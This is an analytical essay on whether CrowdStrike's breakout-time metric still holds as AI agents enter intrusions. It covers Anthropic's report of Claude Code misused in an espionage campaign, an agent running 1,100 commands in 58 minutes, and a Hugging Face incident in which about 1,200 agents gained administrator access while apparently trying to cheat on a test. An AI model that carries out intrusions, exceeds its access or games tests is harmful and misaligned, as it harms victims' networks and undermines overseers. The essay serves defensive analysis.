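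The first half of Meyers's forecast was already true when he made it, since the record was 27 seconds. An agent would struggle to break out in milliseconds, because it has to send the result of each command to a model and wait for an answer before it can choose the next one, which usually takes seconds. A breakout in milliseconds would need a program that already contains every step. Worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have worked like that for decades without AI.

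### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the first documented case of an agent doing most of the work in a hacking campaign. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

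Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. They decided, for example, whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network, so breakout could still be delayed while a person read a summary and approved the next step.

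At its peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. An agent can reach that rate by working on many tasks in parallel, but steps that depend on each other still have to happen in order. Claude also sometimes reported credentials that did not work, and the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's figures measure the rate of requests, which is a poor guide to how soon the agent reached a second machine.

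### The August report and its wider count

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published on 3 August, contains no new breakout time. Earlier editions covered only interactive intrusions, but this one also counts automated attacks because CrowdStrike thinks sophisticated groups now mix the two.

The change makes the report's growth figure hard to interpret. Intrusions rose by about 4%, compared with 27% in the previous edition. CrowdStrike says this is because attackers are putting more effort into complex campaigns and less into crude, high-volume ones. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) warns against putting the two growth rates on one chart. It is also unclear whether the earlier year's total now includes automated attacks. If it doesn't, interactive intrusions grew by less than 4% and may well have fallen.

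A breakout average calculated under the new rule would be even harder to compare with the old one, because a larger share of automated attacks could lower the average even if no attacker got faster. Suppose human intruders still take 29 minutes on average and automated attacks take one minute. The average would be about 21 minutes if automated attacks made up 30% of the cases, and 15 minutes if they made up half.

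Some automated attacks barely fit the definition of a breakout. In March 2026 a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls ALTERED SPIDER tampered with a component of Trivy, a security scanner that many companies' software-building systems download automatically. Every system that fetched the altered version ran code that stole passwords. Malware spread this way can reach many organisations without moving between machines inside any of them.

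In several cases intruders used logins stolen through Trivy to enter victims' cloud systems within hours. Those breakouts took hours if measured from when the malware first ran, but may have taken minutes if measured from when somebody first used the stolen login. Analysts face the same choice of starting point when a criminal buys access from a broker, and they will face it more often with attacks like this one.

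### Faster exploitation is a different clock

The report's main finding about speed concerns the time before a break-in. When researchers disclose a software flaw, someone often publishes working code that shows how to exploit it, called a proof of concept. Among flaws with a public proof of concept, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed from January to June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

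The 88% is a share of exploitation activity, but SiliconANGLE presented it as a share of "cases", which readers could take to mean flaws. One flaw that thousands of people try on the first day could account for much of the 88%, even if attackers took weeks to exploit most others. Some early activity is also harmless. After a researcher released an exploit for a Linux flaw called CopyFail in April, about 94% of what CrowdStrike detected in the first 24 hours was related to testing. But CrowdStrike's hunters also found a Belarusian state group using the exploit against a Ukrainian government body a little over 20 hours after disclosure.

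Fast exploitation gives defenders less time to install a patch. Breakout time starts only after the exploit has worked, so it could stay the same even if exploitation times fell sharply.

In the body of the report, CrowdStrike writes that the pattern of fast exploitation "predates the widespread integration of frontier AI into vulnerability research", and expects advanced models to shorten the times further. CrowdStrike (2026) repeated the point in a blog post about the findings. But in the press release, CrowdStrike (2026) cited fast exploitation by Chinese groups as part of its evidence that AI had become "an operational capability". CrowdStrike does not mention the attackers using AI in the report's account of those attacks, which VAULT PANDA and GENESIS PANDA carried out in December 2025.

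Another statistic from the report has three versions. In the report, detection leads triggered by AI agents are "tracking at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by humans. In the press release, they "grew" at 2.5 times the rate, which could be true even if agents triggered far fewer leads in total. In the blog post, agents produce 2.5 times more leads. Whichever is right, the figure doesn't measure how many intruders use agents, because a lead is only something for an analyst to look at, and employees now run AI agents too. CrowdStrike says the growing volume makes it harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI behaviour.

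The report's most direct statement about AI and the speed of intruders is that AI-written scripts let some of them "achieve objectives faster than they could before", but it gives no times. CrowdStrike also says that what attackers do after exploiting a flaw remains "largely unchanged", which is why its hunters can still recognise it. An agent could go through the same steps much faster, but CrowdStrike was describing familiar intrusions in August, only four weeks before its chief executive described a new era.

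### What CrowdStrike said at Fal.Con

Kurtz opened Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference in Las Vegas, on 1 September. *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the speech at length. Kurtz recalled announcing average breakout times of 62, 48 and 29 minutes in earlier speeches, and said he had been wrong to call the fastest case "machine speed". He now called it "human speed with better tools" and said "breakout time is over". He said CrowdStrike would need another metric for next year's report because attacks now happen at "inference speed", the speed at which an AI model produces its answers.

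Alspach gives the fastest case as 27 minutes, in an editor's bracket, but it should be 27 seconds, as Smith (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike's Fal.Con 2026*. The figures became less accurate as commentators repeated them. Veiga (2026), in *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity*, quotes the analyst Dave Vellante saying that Kurtz's number had gone from two minutes to 72 seconds to 30 seconds. The records CrowdStrike published were 2 minutes 7 seconds, 51 seconds and 27 seconds. SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026) presents Kurtz's claim as a measurement, although he had not announced one.

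Kurtz was also launching products. The main one, SafeMind, uses one AI model to attack a digital copy of a customer's network and another to learn from the attacks and write new defences. A second, Falcon Guardian, monitors and restricts the AI agents running on a company's computers. The claim that breakout time is over helps to sell both products, because if people have no time to respond to an attack, customers need software that responds for them.

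Meyers gave more specific evidence in an interview with theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video channel. He said CrowdStrike had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). They included REVENANT SPIDER, a criminal group that used an agent in an intrusion, and VAULT PANDA, whose agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes while CrowdStrike watched it "learn in real time". TheCUBE was a paid media partner of the conference and CrowdStrike sponsored its coverage, though the channel says sponsors have no editorial control. The interviewers do not seem to have asked how CrowdStrike defines an agentic adversary.

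Twenty-six groups would be about 9% of the 290 or so that CrowdStrike tracks by name, or less if some of the 26 are unnamed clusters. As with the 89% figure for AI-enabled adversaries, a group may be included after using an agent only once. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but finding more such groups in a month than in the previous year suggests that agents were spreading quickly among intruders by the summer of 2026.

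CrowdStrike itself kept using breakout time. Meyers cited the 29-minute average and the 27-second record in the same interview. The day after Kurtz's speech, CrowdStrike (2026) opened a product announcement with both figures and wrote that the average "is now 29 minutes".

### Three seconds per command

VAULT PANDA's agent is the best available evidence of what inference speed means in practice. It ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every 3.2 seconds. A person who took 20 seconds to read each result and type the next command would have needed about six hours.

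This is clearly faster than a human intruder, but it isn't instantaneous. At that pace an agent runs eight commands in 27 seconds and about 550 in 29 minutes, so its breakout time depends on how many it needs. An agent that finds an administrator's password on its first try could beat the record, while one that needs 200 attempts would take more than ten minutes. A person who arrives with a working login and knows where to use it may need only a few commands, and could easily be quicker than the agent.

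Meyers did not say when VAULT PANDA's agent reached a second machine, or whether it did. He described the case as "an entire intrusion operation conducted in minutes" and compared it with the 29-minute average. The operation took 58 minutes, twice that average, and any breakout could have happened at any point during it. VAULT PANDA is a Chinese state group, so the case would not have counted towards the average, which covers only criminal groups.

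Kurtz's main example is about scale more than speed. It is a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Smith, roughly 1,200 agents took more than 17,000 actions without a human operating them, and gained administrator access across several internal clusters of machines. The agents ran on OpenAI models and were trying to cheat on a test. Kurtz said Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense".

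However, his account doesn't support the claim that there is "no time at all" to respond to such attacks. He said that Hugging Face's security tools detected the activity but didn't raise enough alarms for anyone to page the administrators, and that this "cost them time", which implies they had some time to respond. More alarms might have let people limit the damage, even against 1,200 agents.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on simulated networks to find out what agents can do. If a model can take over such a network unaided, an intruder with a comparable model may not need a skilled crew to find a path through an unfamiliar network. That would weaken Alperovitch's argument that breakout time measures skill, which depended on such crews being scarce.

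Such a test is less informative about breakout time if nobody is defending the network, because an agent can try hundreds of things without being caught. On a monitored network, each failed login gives the defenders a chance to detect the agent, and an agent that slows down to avoid notice loses some of its advantage.

People also still set the pace of many of the intrusions CrowdStrike described in 2026. The number of intrusions that probably began with vishing doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and CrowdStrike attributes the method's success to direct conversation between people. SNARKY SPIDER, which got from an account takeover to data theft in under five minutes, downloads files by hand. In March, OVERCAST PANDA, a Chinese state group, installed spyware on laptops that conference guests had probably left in their hotel rooms during dinner.

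### When software does the containing

Kurtz's claim is more plausible if he means that people can no longer respond in time. The 1-10-60 rule was already too slow to stop the average criminal, and agents will make it too slow to stop more criminals. The obvious answer is automatic containment, in which software stops a program, disconnects a machine or cancels a login without waiting for a person's approval.

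CrowdStrike's software already does some of this. It automatically blocked VAULT PANDA's malware in one of the December 2025 attacks, and it shut down the Belarusian group's remote-control program as soon as it started. Software can identify malicious programs like these more easily than an intruder who logs in with a real employee's password.

In one case from February 2026, the criminal group CORDIAL SPIDER phoned an employee and got them to enter their login details on a fake page. The group logged in a minute later. At minute four it registered its own device to approve future logins, which alerted CrowdStrike's hunters. They spent six minutes confirming what was happening and told the customer at minute ten. The customer removed the device at minute 16 and cut off the group's sessions at minute 19, before the group had taken any data.

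People therefore accounted for 15 of the 19 minutes. Software that acted on the first alert could have ended the intrusion at around four minutes. Nineteen minutes was fast enough against CORDIAL SPIDER that day. It would have been far too slow against SNARKY SPIDER's fastest case, where even a four-minute response would have left less than a minute to spare.

Employees register new phones all the time, so software that locks an account whenever a new phone is registered will mostly lock out staff. CrowdStrike's hunters send customers roughly one notification or alert for every 140,000 leads, and automatic containment has to be about as selective. A false alarm on an ordinary laptop takes up an hour of somebody's time, but one on a hospital server or a payment system could do as much harm as an intruder.

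According to Smith, CrowdStrike claims that SafeMind catches 52% more real threats than general-purpose models and fixes problems 48 times faster. Without the underlying times, a customer can't tell whether SafeMind is fast enough to stop a 27-second breakout. The false alarm rate would be at least as useful as those times.

Breakout time still matters once software does the containing, but the average no longer does. A company whose software reacts within 30 seconds needs to know what share of breakouts take less than 30 seconds, which neither the 29-minute average nor the 27-second record shows. If the share is one in a thousand, further speed is worth little and the money would be better spent on spotting intruders who use real passwords. If it is one in five, the company has to make it harder for intruders to reach a second machine, for example by limiting which computers can connect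 to each other.

### What could replace it

Kurtz did not say what the new metric would be. The simplest candidate is the share of intrusions that defenders stop before the intruder reaches a second system. It would include defenders' successes, which the breakout average leaves out, and it would work equally well whether the intruder is a person, a script or an agent. However, it would miss undetected intrusions, and a company that sells detection would be measuring its own performance.

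Measuring time to first harm, such as data leaving the network, would cover intruders who never need a second machine. The result might be less dramatic, since Sophos's median time to data theft was 79 hours in 2025. A median could also obscure the five-minute thefts, as the breakout average does, so a firm would have to publish the fast end of the range as well.

Agents that work in parallel make it hard to use any measure that depends on the order of events. In a product announcement, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said that agents already attack several systems at the same time (CrowdStrike, 2026). If an agent enters three machines at once through the same flaw, it is not obvious which machine is the beachhead or whether any lateral movement has taken place. It would make more sense to count the systems and accounts an intruder controlled by the time defenders removed it. That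 number describes the damage better than breakout time does, although it would need adjusting for the size of the network.

CrowdStrike could also keep breakout time and publish it separately for people, scripts and agents. This would show directly whether agents are faster, provided that analysts can tell the three apart. But speed is one of the main clues that an agent is at work. If analysts use it to help label intrusions, they will mistake slow agents for people, and agents will look fast even if they aren't. Analysts would have to base the labels on other evidence, such as recovered instructions to a model or records from the company that runs it.

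If CrowdStrike keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish its next Global Threat Report in about February 2027. If that report gives an average breakout time for 2026, readers will need to know whether the average includes automated attacks before they compare it with 29 minutes.
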